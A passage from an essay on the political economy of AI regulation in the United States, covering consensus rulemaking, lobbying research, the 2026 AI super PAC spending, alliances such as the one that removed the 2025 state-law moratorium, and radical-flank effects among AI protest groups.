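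Coglianese argues that seeking consensus creates disputes of its own. Groups fight over who gets a seat, and later over what the agreement meant and whether the agency kept to it. Participants who have made concessions are also angrier if the final rule disappoints them. A rule on cleaner petrol shows several of these problems. Car makers, oil companies, fuel producers and environmentalists agreed on a proposal, but the American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part, sued within ten days of the final rule. An association of tank-truck operators, which had no seat on the committee, sued about two months later. Venezuela and Brazil then successfully challenged part of the rule at the World Trade Organization.

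Coglianese found that agencies were more likely to have chosen their less contentious rules for negotiation than their most contentious ones, so the selection probably did not bias the comparison against negotiation. Only five of the 35 rules had estimated costs above $100 million a year, and official guidance told agencies to choose subjects that affected few parties and did not require anyone to compromise a fundamental value.

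Harter replied that Coglianese's measurements were flawed and that some delays had nothing to do with the negotiations. One rule, for example, took longer because the EPA merged it into a larger one after Congress changed the law. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) answered that Harter had no credible evidence that negotiation produced better rules.

Freeman and Langbein make a stronger defence of negotiation by looking beyond time and lawsuits. Using a two-phase study of EPA rulemaking, they conclude that negotiation was better at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust. It also increased legitimacy, which they define as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it. Smaller and poorer groups reported having fewer resources than their larger partners, but this did not seem to give the larger ones undue influence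 over the results. These are real benefits, though legitimacy defined this way does not measure whether the groups left out accept the rule. Coglianese's study did not measure compliance, so it leaves open the argument that consensus improves it.

The EPA usually negotiated how to carry out a law that Congress had already passed. A company that refused to agree could still expect a regulation, possibly one that was worse for it. A developer negotiating over a first federal AI law may face no such threat. Campaigners might therefore do better to win a legal duty first and then negotiate the details, such as what an auditor should measure.

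### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to build broad agreement before writing a law. With one other Democrat and two Republicans, he held nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums from September to December 2023. More than 150 people took part, including technology executives, researchers, union leaders and civil-rights advocates. At the first meeting, Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand.

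The question was too general to settle what a law should require. Someone who wanted licences for frontier models and someone who wanted only voluntary standards could both answer yes. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development. The roadmap was much less specific about regulation, which it largely left to the Senate's committees. Civil-society groups complained that it gave too little attention to AI's present harms.

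The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general law on frontier models. The search for consensus was not necessarily the reason, since the forums may have taught senators a good deal about AI and an election year left little time to legislate. But agreement among the participants would not have been enough to pass a law, because Republicans controlled the House throughout and none of their leaders hosted the forums.

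## Organised industry, public attention and campaign money

To influence the politicians who must approve a law, companies lobby them and pay for election advertising. Supporters of strict AI rules therefore have to expect well-funded opposition. The 2026 elections and research on lobbying give some idea of when such opposition wins.

### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few people with a lot at stake will often organise when a large public does not, even if the public has more at stake in total. A law benefits people whether or not they campaigned for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. That reason is stronger in a large group, where each member gains little and one contribution makes almost no difference.

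Suppose an audit law would cost five AI developers $200 million each, or $1 billion in all, and would be worth $10 to each of 250 million people, or $2.5 billion in all. Suppose also that either side could change the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points with a $20 million campaign. A campaign against the law would be worth $40 million to each developer (20% of $200 million), so a single developer would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. A campaign for the law would be worth $500 million to the public, or 25 times its cost, but each person's share would be only $2, and contributing that much would not noticeably change the law's chance of passing.

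Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem by offering members benefits that outsiders could not get, such as cheap insurance. A rich donor can also pay for everyone. In *Regulating AI*, the Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) concludes from Olson's work that the weight of organised groups predicts political outcomes better than opinion polls do.

### Who pays and who gains

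Large groups of people do sometimes win. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to explain when they do by asking whether people expect a policy's costs and benefits to fall on a few or on many.

| Type of politics | Who pays | Who gains | Typical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Many | Few | Licences that protect a profession from competition | A freeze on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them |
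| Interest-group | Few | Few | Labour law, which sets employers against unions | Payments from AI developers to publishers |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Old-age pensions | Public money for AI safety research |
| Entrepreneurial | Few | Many | Pollution limits | Compulsory audits of frontier developers |

Most frontier AI rules are closest to entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay to reduce risks for everyone. Opponents argue that the rules would harm everyone by slowing growth and weakening the country's position against China. If voters agreed, the dispute would look more like majoritarian politics. It also has some features of interest-group politics, because AI companies and their investors fund both sides.

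In Wilson's account, an entrepreneurial law needs someone to act for an unorganised public. That person uses a scandal or crisis to put opponents on the defensive and connects the law to a widely shared value, such as health.

### The 1966 car-safety law

Wilson's best-known example is Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Nader argued that manufacturers were selling cars they knew how to make safer, including General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. Nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, but the industry mostly blamed drivers.

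General Motors hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his politics and sex life. Reporters exposed the investigation in March 1966, and the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a Senate hearing that month. The manufacturers had wanted to keep safety standards voluntary, but in April their trade association accepted federal ones. The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to 0, and the House passed its own by 371 to 0. In September President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that let the government set compulsory safety standards for new cars.

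Nader did not do this alone. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had begun hearings on car safety before the book came out, and Johnson had already asked Congress for a traffic-safety law. The manufacturers kept some influence over the details, and Congress left out criminal penalties for wilful violations. But they agreed to federal standards only after they had lost the public argument. That sequence matters for any coalition facing a united industry, because the campaign's success led to the manufacturers' consent rather than depending on it.

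### When the public is watching

The detectives turned a technical subject into a national story. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) explains why public attention would weaken an industry. He studied rules on hostile takeovers, which matter greatly to managers but rarely interest voters. Political parties left the subject alone, and managers largely got the rules they wanted because they had better lobbyists and legislators deferred to them. Campaign donations were not the main source of their influence. In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper concludes that managers' disproportionate influence over the rules shrinks as the public cares more about an issue.

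*Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which seemed dull until the energy company Enron collapsed. After that, business could no longer control the outcome. Mark Smith found a similar pattern in more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. According to American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side.

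However, the public rarely follows every detail of a policy. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper concluded that quiet lobbying was still succeeding in a period of populism and loud political conflict. Voters might follow a fight over whether to audit AI developers and then ignore an agency's later decision about what auditors must check. Campaigners who rely on public anger therefore have a reason to get the most important duties into the law itself.

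### How well money predicts success

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tested how far money decides lobbying disputes in Washington. They drew lobbyists at random from official disclosure reports, with the most active organisations most likely to be selected, and asked each lobbyist which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes, whereas earlier researchers had often studied dramatic cases or bills close to passing.

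Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one side, which gave 214 sides. They followed each issue for about four years. They report in their synopsis that about 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The better-funded side won only half the time, according to Endeavors. Defending the status quo was one of the best single predictors of success.

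Money predicted so little partly because each side of an issue usually included both rich and poor groups, as Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues point out in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*. About 40% of the advocates were government officials, so a poor group could also have a powerful ally in office.

These findings do not show that money has little influence on policy. The laws in force when the study began already reflected earlier lobbying, so wealthy groups may have had less left to ask for. The sample included only issues that someone was paying a lobbyist to work on, so it left out problems that nobody had the money to raise. It probably also undercounted disputes in courts and agencies. The interviews took place years before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but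 may not coordinate with candidates.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes a less comforting result from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Across more than 2,000 policy questions, they found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both results could be right. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues argue that business can get its way when it has no opponents, or when its opponents cannot afford to contest every issue. Extra money may add little once both sides are organised and active, but a side with no money may never get that far.

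### The two AI networks

In 2026 both sides of the AI dispute had money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and one set of national rules, started in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the approach to the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on elections to resist strict regulation.

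Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its leaders are two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, but ruled out spending the money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. A few wealthy backers paid for much of the campaign, so it is not an example of millions of ordinary people overcoming Olson's problem.

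The networks' policies overlap more than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future accepted New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor weakened its reporting requirements and penalties. Carson would accept federal preemption as part of a comprehensive national law.

Published totals for the two networks differ widely because they measure different things.

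| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, including both networks | Campaign Legal Center |
| $140 million | Money that Leading the Future announced as committed to it | NDTV Profit |
| $76 million | Receipts of Leading the Future's main committee to 14 October | Libnanews |
| $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
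| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |

Announced totals can include pledges and money for affiliated groups, while a federal filing shows what one committee received. Leading the Future's main committee paid out $52 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, so adding those committees' advertising to the $52 million would count the same dollars twice. The networks' own spending figures add up to $117 million, well above the $79 million for House and Senate seats. Part of the gap is spending on other races, including more than $2 million from Leading the Future on the election for governor of Florida.

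### The Bores primary

The two networks' most expensive race was Alex Bores's run for Congress in Manhattan. Bores, a New York state legislator, had written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that groups favouring regulation spent more than $18 million to support him, including roughly $12 million from Public First. Later reports raised Public First's share to $15 million. Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also wanted a moratorium on data centres.

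Leading the Future had defeated Bores without getting a friendlier member of Congress. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack and that the backlash lifted him (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin may be right, but $18 million of supportive advertising would also have helped Bores. Lasher benefited from $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). With so much money on every side, nobody can tell from this race whether the attack reduced or increased Bores's vote.

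The attack was probably also meant to warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending partly serves to show what happens to those who lead a push for regulation. But the attack was expensive for Leading the Future. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, decided not to give again.

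### The retreat from contested races

Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge attributes this to the industry noticing how unpopular AI was. Primaries may also have been better value, since fewer people vote in them and the winner of a primary in a safe seat usually enters Congress. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Leading the Future said that primary spending did more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI.

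The main exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (about $4.1 million according to some other reports) on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

The evidence does not show that AI money lost Graham the seat. Republicans did badly across the country, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes much of this to the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a general Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races.

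### Win rates and access

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and at least 41 won. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. These win rates, at least 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of which network changed more results. Even if its money changed no results, a super PAC that backed 40 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning and 10 who each had an even chance could expect about 44 wins out of 50, or 88%.

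The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, shows how large this effect can be. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers. Leading the Future's record in close races also looks much worse than 85%. Besides Graham, it backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, though a Democrat it had supported in a primary held a contested Florida seat. A fairer test would compare each result with a forecast made before the money arrived.

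Donors can still have good reasons to support a candidate who is certain to win. The money may get them a meeting with a member of an important committee, who can delay a bill or ask for changes to it. Because a federal bill can fail at so many points, this access can be worth more to a group defending the status quo than a few extra seats would be to its opponents.

Leading the Future is only partly such a group, because it can benefit from delay when Congress considers strict rules but also wants a new federal law to override state ones. It needs 60 Senate votes to pass that law, and until it gets them, states can continue to legislate. Access to politicians does not guarantee their agreement. Byron Donalds, whom the network supported for governor of Florida, later came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries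 in the House races, has called for federal guardrails.

### A race between regulators and industry

Callander argues that waiting to regulate AI is dangerous because the industry's political power will grow over time. Policymakers do not yet know which rules are best, and they can learn much of what they need only by watching people use the technology. But wider use also makes the industry larger and better able to block regulation, so policymakers may no longer be able to pass the best rules by the time they know what those are.

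In this account, an industry's power depends on its money, public sympathy for it, how many votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, and where those voters live. Callander suggests two ways to slow the growth of that power. Congress could give an agency authority over AI early, since the industry would then need a new law to take it away. Government could also shape the market so that money, jobs and public sympathy do not all end up with the same firms. Ideally, companies would compete politically as well as commercially, and reveal useful information about the technology as they lobbied against each other.

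The 2026 election supports part of this argument. Within about a year, AI investors built one of the country's largest single-issue political operations. But they lacked public sympathy, and two-thirds of voters in an exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good. The industry was also divided, much as Callander had hoped, and its pro-regulation wing outspent the other wing in the Bores race.

Callander's own warning example, crypto, has become less clear-cut, because political power that comes from money can evidently shrink as well as grow. After the industry's heavy spending in 2024, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar. But a broader bill backed by the industry stalled in September 2026 without the 60 Senate votes it needed, according to IBTimes UK. Fairshake's losses followed in November.

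One election in a bad year for Republicans cannot settle a claim about the long run. AI companies may gain many more employees and shareholders, and Leading the Future still had over $20 million left and planned to spend again in 2028. The argument has a more basic weakness, which is that voters learn from harm just as regulators do. If Culpepper is right, an industry should lose influence once its harms become a public issue, as car makers did in 1966. Callander's race is therefore most worrying for dangers that remain technical and out of sight until a disaster. Many of the risks that frontier AI rules address are like this, which strengthens the case for giving an agency authority early.

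## Alliances between groups that disagree

Campaigners who cannot match an industry's money can form an alliance of convenience with groups outside their own coalition. Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that American interest groups split into two party camps when they endorse and fund candidates but form much more mixed alliances on bills, according to The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009).

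### What an unlike ally adds and costs

An ally may reach legislators whom the original campaigners cannot. A Republican senator who pays little attention to a privacy group may listen to a pastor or police chief from their home state. Allies also add credibility, especially if people expect them to take the other side. When a business association and a charity back the same bill, legislators can infer that the two have settled some of their differences and that the bill is unlikely to provoke strong opposition.

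These alliances can also have major drawbacks. Suppose a safety group wants AI developers to publish independent audits, and a business association will support audits only if the results stay confidential. The safety group must then choose between a stronger bill and a broader alliance. Partners may also quarrel over credit, since many organisations raise money by pointing to their victories. Each partner's supporters may object to the groups it works with.

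Legislators also have a reason to be wary of such alliances. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) models two groups that test whether a proposal is good and choose which results to show a policymaker. In Dodyk's illustration, a proposal has a 25% chance of being good before any test. If the groups lobby separately, each tests its own proposal, and a favourable result raises that chance to 60%. A coalition has one proposal and can test it twice. If the first test goes badly, the coalition can run the second and show only that one. The policymaker knows this, so a favourable result from the coalition raises the chance to only about 51%. A policymaker whose alternative has a 50% chance of being good will still accept the coalition's proposal, but would have got a better one on average if the groups had competed.

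### When diverse coalitions succeed

Lobbyists rank coalitions among their most effective tactics, but the first studies found that working in a coalition either made no difference to lobbying success or was associated with less of it. Later researchers asked which coalitions succeed. According to Dodyk, a 2012 study of federal agency rules by David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found that coalitions had influence when their members agreed on a position and when some members could supply technical information. Agreement within a coalition is much easier to reach than consensus among all stakeholders.

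Nelson and Yackee's study was one of three that drew on 36 Department of Transportation rules and almost 500 public comments. The department had invited comments on each rule before drafting it, so researchers could compare early commenters' requests with the draft. In a later review, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, Yackee (2019) calls the evidence of influence suggestive and warns that such studies have trouble establishing cause. A group that asks for what an agency already planned to do will look influential.

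In the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform, advocates for the poor, who had little money of their own, worked with a wide range of partners to pool resources and get information to policymakers. Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) argues that these alliances gave them influence they would otherwise have lacked. The law still imposed time limits and work requirements that many of these advocates opposed, so an alliance can affect a law's contents even if it loses the main argument.

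Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) compared diverse and uniform coalitions among 122 that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, coalitions that united different kinds of interests got what they wanted significantly more often than uniform ones. On issues that attracted little lobbying, diversity was associated with less success. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so broad support matters more to them. Pressure from rivals also gives the partners a reason to overcome their differences. When there is little lobbying, the partners still have the trouble of working together but gain less from it.

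Geoffrey Lorenz describes his study of a much larger American sample in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He collected the public positions that interest groups took on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and checked which bills congressional committees took up. Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from many industries and causes. The supporters' campaign donations made almost no difference, and large coalitions did slightly worse than small ones, other things being equal. Lorenz suggests that committee chairs have little time and use a diverse set of supporters as a sign that a bill could pass.

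The pattern was stronger under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy both parties. One of the divided Congresses in Lorenz's data (2007 to 2009) had Democratic majorities and a Republican president, the same arrangement that begins in January 2027. But Lorenz measured whether a committee took up a bill, which is only an early step towards enactment. The causation could also run the other way, because organisations have more reason to endorse a bill that already looks likely to advance.

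Lorenz illustrates the argument with two Republican bills from 2017. More organisations opposed the party's tax cut than supported it, but the supporters represented a wider range of interests, and the bill passed. The opponents of the bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act were more diverse than its supporters, and the bill failed. Lorenz thinks their opposition may have given political cover to the Republican senators who voted no.

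Federal agencies seem to respond to a different kind of diversity. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) studied comments that groups had signed jointly on nearly 350 proposed rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, but did not favour bipartisan coalitions or those dominated by business. Coalitions also had more influence when few people were paying attention, which is roughly the opposite of Junk's result, possibly because officials drafting a technical rule mainly want information, while politicians in a public fight want protection from criticism. The two studies measured attention and success differently, so their results may not conflict.

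A coalition can have many apparent advantages and still fail. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) describes a campaign to get Congress to repeal a 3% federal tax on telephone bills. The campaign had diverse, bipartisan and well-connected members, the public was likely to support it, and nobody actively opposed it. Congress still did not repeal the tax, though the Internal Revenue Service later stopped collecting it on long-distance and wireless calls.

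Frontier AI now attracts heavy lobbying and much attention, so Junk's and Lorenz's results both suggest that diverse support would help a bill in Congress. The case for partners from both parties is weaker once an agency is writing the details.

### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

The most successful alliance in American AI politics so far was formed to block a clause in President Trump's budget bill. House Republicans added the clause in May 2025, and it would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

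The clause threatened people who had little else in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that the clause would leave consumers unprotected. About 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed their own letter. In late June, a group of 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked Senate leaders to drop the clause. State officials mainly wanted to keep their power to legislate.

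Child-safety groups feared that the budget bill's clause restricting state AI laws would undermine laws on chatbots and social media, and unions feared it would undermine rules on how employers use AI. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. Groups worried about catastrophic risk expected states to regulate frontier developers before Congress did. Some populist conservatives, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, distrusted the technology companies and saw the clause as a favour to them. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known it contained the clause and would have voted against it if she had. Anthropic's chief executive also objected to the clause.

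In the Senate, Ted Cruz had tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Democrats and their allies had 47 votes, so they needed only four of the 53 Republicans to remove the moratorium. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had voiced objections.

On 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The compromise offered child-safety groups and musicians what they most wanted, but gave the unions and safety groups much less. If it had held, it could have split the alliance and deprived the remaining opponents of the Republican votes they needed.

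The deal failed because of its wording. A state law would stay exempt from the moratorium only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Opponents pointed out that almost any serious rule on chatbots burdens the companies that run them, so those companies could use the phrase to attack the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Child-safety advocates and conservative activists both rejected the deal. Blackburn abandoned it on 30 June, saying that the text was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted to remove it on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

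The margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it, because the compromise had collapsed and voting for a losing clause would have gained him nothing. Blackburn's change of mind is better evidence of the alliance's influence than the 99 votes. The role of governors and attorneys general also fits a study by Christine Mahoney and Frank Baumgartner, which, according to Dodyk's summary, found that coalitions that include government officials are likely to succeed in Congress. But nobody can say how many Republicans would have opposed the moratorium anyway because they support states' rights.

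### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Opponents of a measure need to agree only that they prefer the status quo to it, while supporters of a new law must all prefer the same law to the status quo.

Suppose 30 senators want strict federal rules for AI developers, 25 want to leave AI to the states, 20 want federal rules only on child safety, and 25 want a moratorium on state laws. The first three groups have 75 votes against the moratorium. But if each group prefers the status quo to any other group's plan, no plan gets more than 30 votes.

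The real alliance had similar divisions. Hawley wanted the federal government to test advanced models, while Greene wanted power to stay with the states. Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal laws on children's safety and privacy, and she was willing to let those federal laws override state law. A legislator who voted with the safety groups in July 2025 could therefore consistently vote against them on a federal bill.

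Blocking preemption still helped supporters of regulation a lot. States could still regulate AI, and three months later California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier developers. But a blocking alliance has to defeat every attempt, and supporters of preemption tried again before the end of the year.

### Arnold and Toner's shared agenda

To enact regulation, groups that disagree need proposals that each of them likes for its own reasons. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) looked for such proposals for the catastrophic-risk and AI-ethics camps. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Toner had earlier sat on OpenAI's board.

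They thought the feud between the camps was helping the industry. Many AI-ethics advocates dismissed talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick to distract from the damage companies were already doing, while many catastrophic-risk advocates regarded present harms as trivial by comparison. Opponents of both camps drew less of a distinction between them. One venture capitalist's manifesto listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy".

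Arnold and Toner's list has six items. Progress on them by early December 2026 was uneven.

| Policy | Progress into law | Proposed, voluntary or undone |
|---|---|---|
| Public expertise in AI | New York's RAISE Act provides for a state office to oversee frontier developers | Trump revoked the 2023 order under which federal agencies had been recruiting AI specialists |
| Better ways to measure AI's abilities and risks | No general federal mandate | A federal centre tests some models by agreement with their developers |
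| Independent audits | SB 53 does not require them | The FRONTIER Act would, and six companies promised outside auditors in their accord with Trump |
| Tracking of AI incidents | California, New York and the EU require frontier developers to report serious incidents | The United States has no federal investigator of AI incidents like those for aviation |
| Disclosure by developers | California, New York and the EU require it | The federal accord does not make it compulsory |
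| Liability for harm | A revised EU directive on defective products covers software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 | Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a US bill in 2025, and the EU dropped a separate directive on AI liability |

Disclosure and incident reporting have made the most progress, though the laws still fall short of the public incident-tracking system, backed by powers to investigate, that Arnold and Toner proposed. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the public gets an anonymised summary each year. Audits and liability would cost companies more and have made much less progress. Agreement between the two camps may therefore be necessary for some of these laws, but it does little to reduce the industry's resistance.

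Groups with different concerns about AI have worked together on at least one law, SB 53. Its sponsors included Encode, which works on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. They did not have to agree on which danger was worse, because both could use the information that the law requires developers to publish.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and data centres

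In March 2026 a much broader group of organisations and public figures, including labour and religious groups as well as Bannon, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its demands included safety tests before companies release AI products, limits on developing superintelligence and legal accountability for AI companies.

The declaration is evidence that some unlikely allies will put their names to frontier rules, but weaker evidence that they would work for them. Signing required little of them, and they did not have to choose between their own priorities and someone else's. A union that signed might still accept a federal bill with strong protections for workers and nothing on superintelligence. A better test will come when a bill's authors offer to drop the frontier provisions in return for something that the other signatories want more. The failed compromise of June 2025 was such a test,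 and the alliance passed it, but partly because the offer was badly worded.

Local opponents of data centres are more numerous and have already blocked projects in Indiana and Missouri, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the institutions behind them. It identified alliances and public visibility as one of five factors that affected the results, and found that success was often partial or reversible. The cases are well documented and high-profile, so the study cannot show how often an alliance decides the outcome. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats in the November elections.

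Most of these campaigners have not asked for frontier rules, and a company can often resolve their complaints by paying for its own power supply or building in another county, without changing how it trains its models. A family whose bills stop rising has less reason to stay in the campaign, even though the safety groups' concern remains. Blocking one site also does little to slow frontier development if the developer can find another.

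Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to tie the two causes together in 2026 by introducing a bill to halt new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. This would give safety advocates a share of the local movement's political strength, since companies could not resume building until there were national rules. But they could also lose supporters who want strict rules for AI models but think the country needs more computing power.

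Safety advocates disagree about whether to pursue such alliances. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a broad movement would adopt popular but ineffective demands and drop catastrophic risk. He thinks safety advocates' main strengths are expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, worries about allies who misunderstand the facts. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the two sides struggle to agree even on how much water data centres use.

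Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues the opposite. He expects Congress to respond to whichever organised groups turn up, so safety advocates who stay out of mass politics will find their concerns left out. *Transformer*'s "The AI safety movement needs normies" cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. The poll partly supports both men. Catastrophic-risk advocates are unlikely to build a mass movement around their own concern, but allies who rank that concern last will also be the first to give it up in a compromise.

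Safety advocates could reasonably build different alliances for blocking a measure and for passing a new law. Broad alliances are well suited to stopping a measure that threatens everyone, and Leicht's objection has little force there because nobody has to draft anything. To pass a new law, advocates need allies like those in Arnold and Toner's list, who want a particular clause for their own reasons and would lose something if it disappeared.

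### Radical flanks

Allies can agree about the danger and still disagree about how much to demand. Safety advocates range from those who want developers to publish their safety plans to those who want all frontier development to stop. Sociologists use the term "radical flank" for the part of a movement whose demands or tactics go further than those of its moderates. A radical flank can help the moderates by making them look reasonable or by drawing attention to the cause. It can also harm them if the public associates the whole movement with its most extreme members.

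A 1984 study by the sociologist Herbert Haines found that radicals had a positive effect on moderate groups' funding in the American civil-rights movement. Haines tracked the income that the main organisations received from outside supporters between 1957 and 1970. As Black militancy and urban unrest grew during the 1960s, moderate groups such as the National Urban League received much more money from foundations, companies and the federal government. Haines concluded that white donors had turned to the moderates partly because the radicals alarmed them. The timing fits, but major civil-rights laws and heavy news coverage in the same years could also have increased donations. The evidence also concerns funding rather than changes in the law.

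Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. When the radical group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group went up, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison and participants identified with them more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. The experiments measured opinions just after participants read a short description, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether it would influence a legislator.

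Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 in which Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests. A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and people who followed the news closely could have heard more about both the protesters and the wider cause. Simpson also worked on this study, so the two teams were not wholly separate.

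Cathy Rogers, another of its authors, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that it had failed. Researchers at Social Change Lab, where Rogers works, credit the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

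### AI protest groups and calls for a pause

AI's radical flank is still small. In 2025, activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day protest. In March 2026 he organised a march in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, does not let its members break the law.

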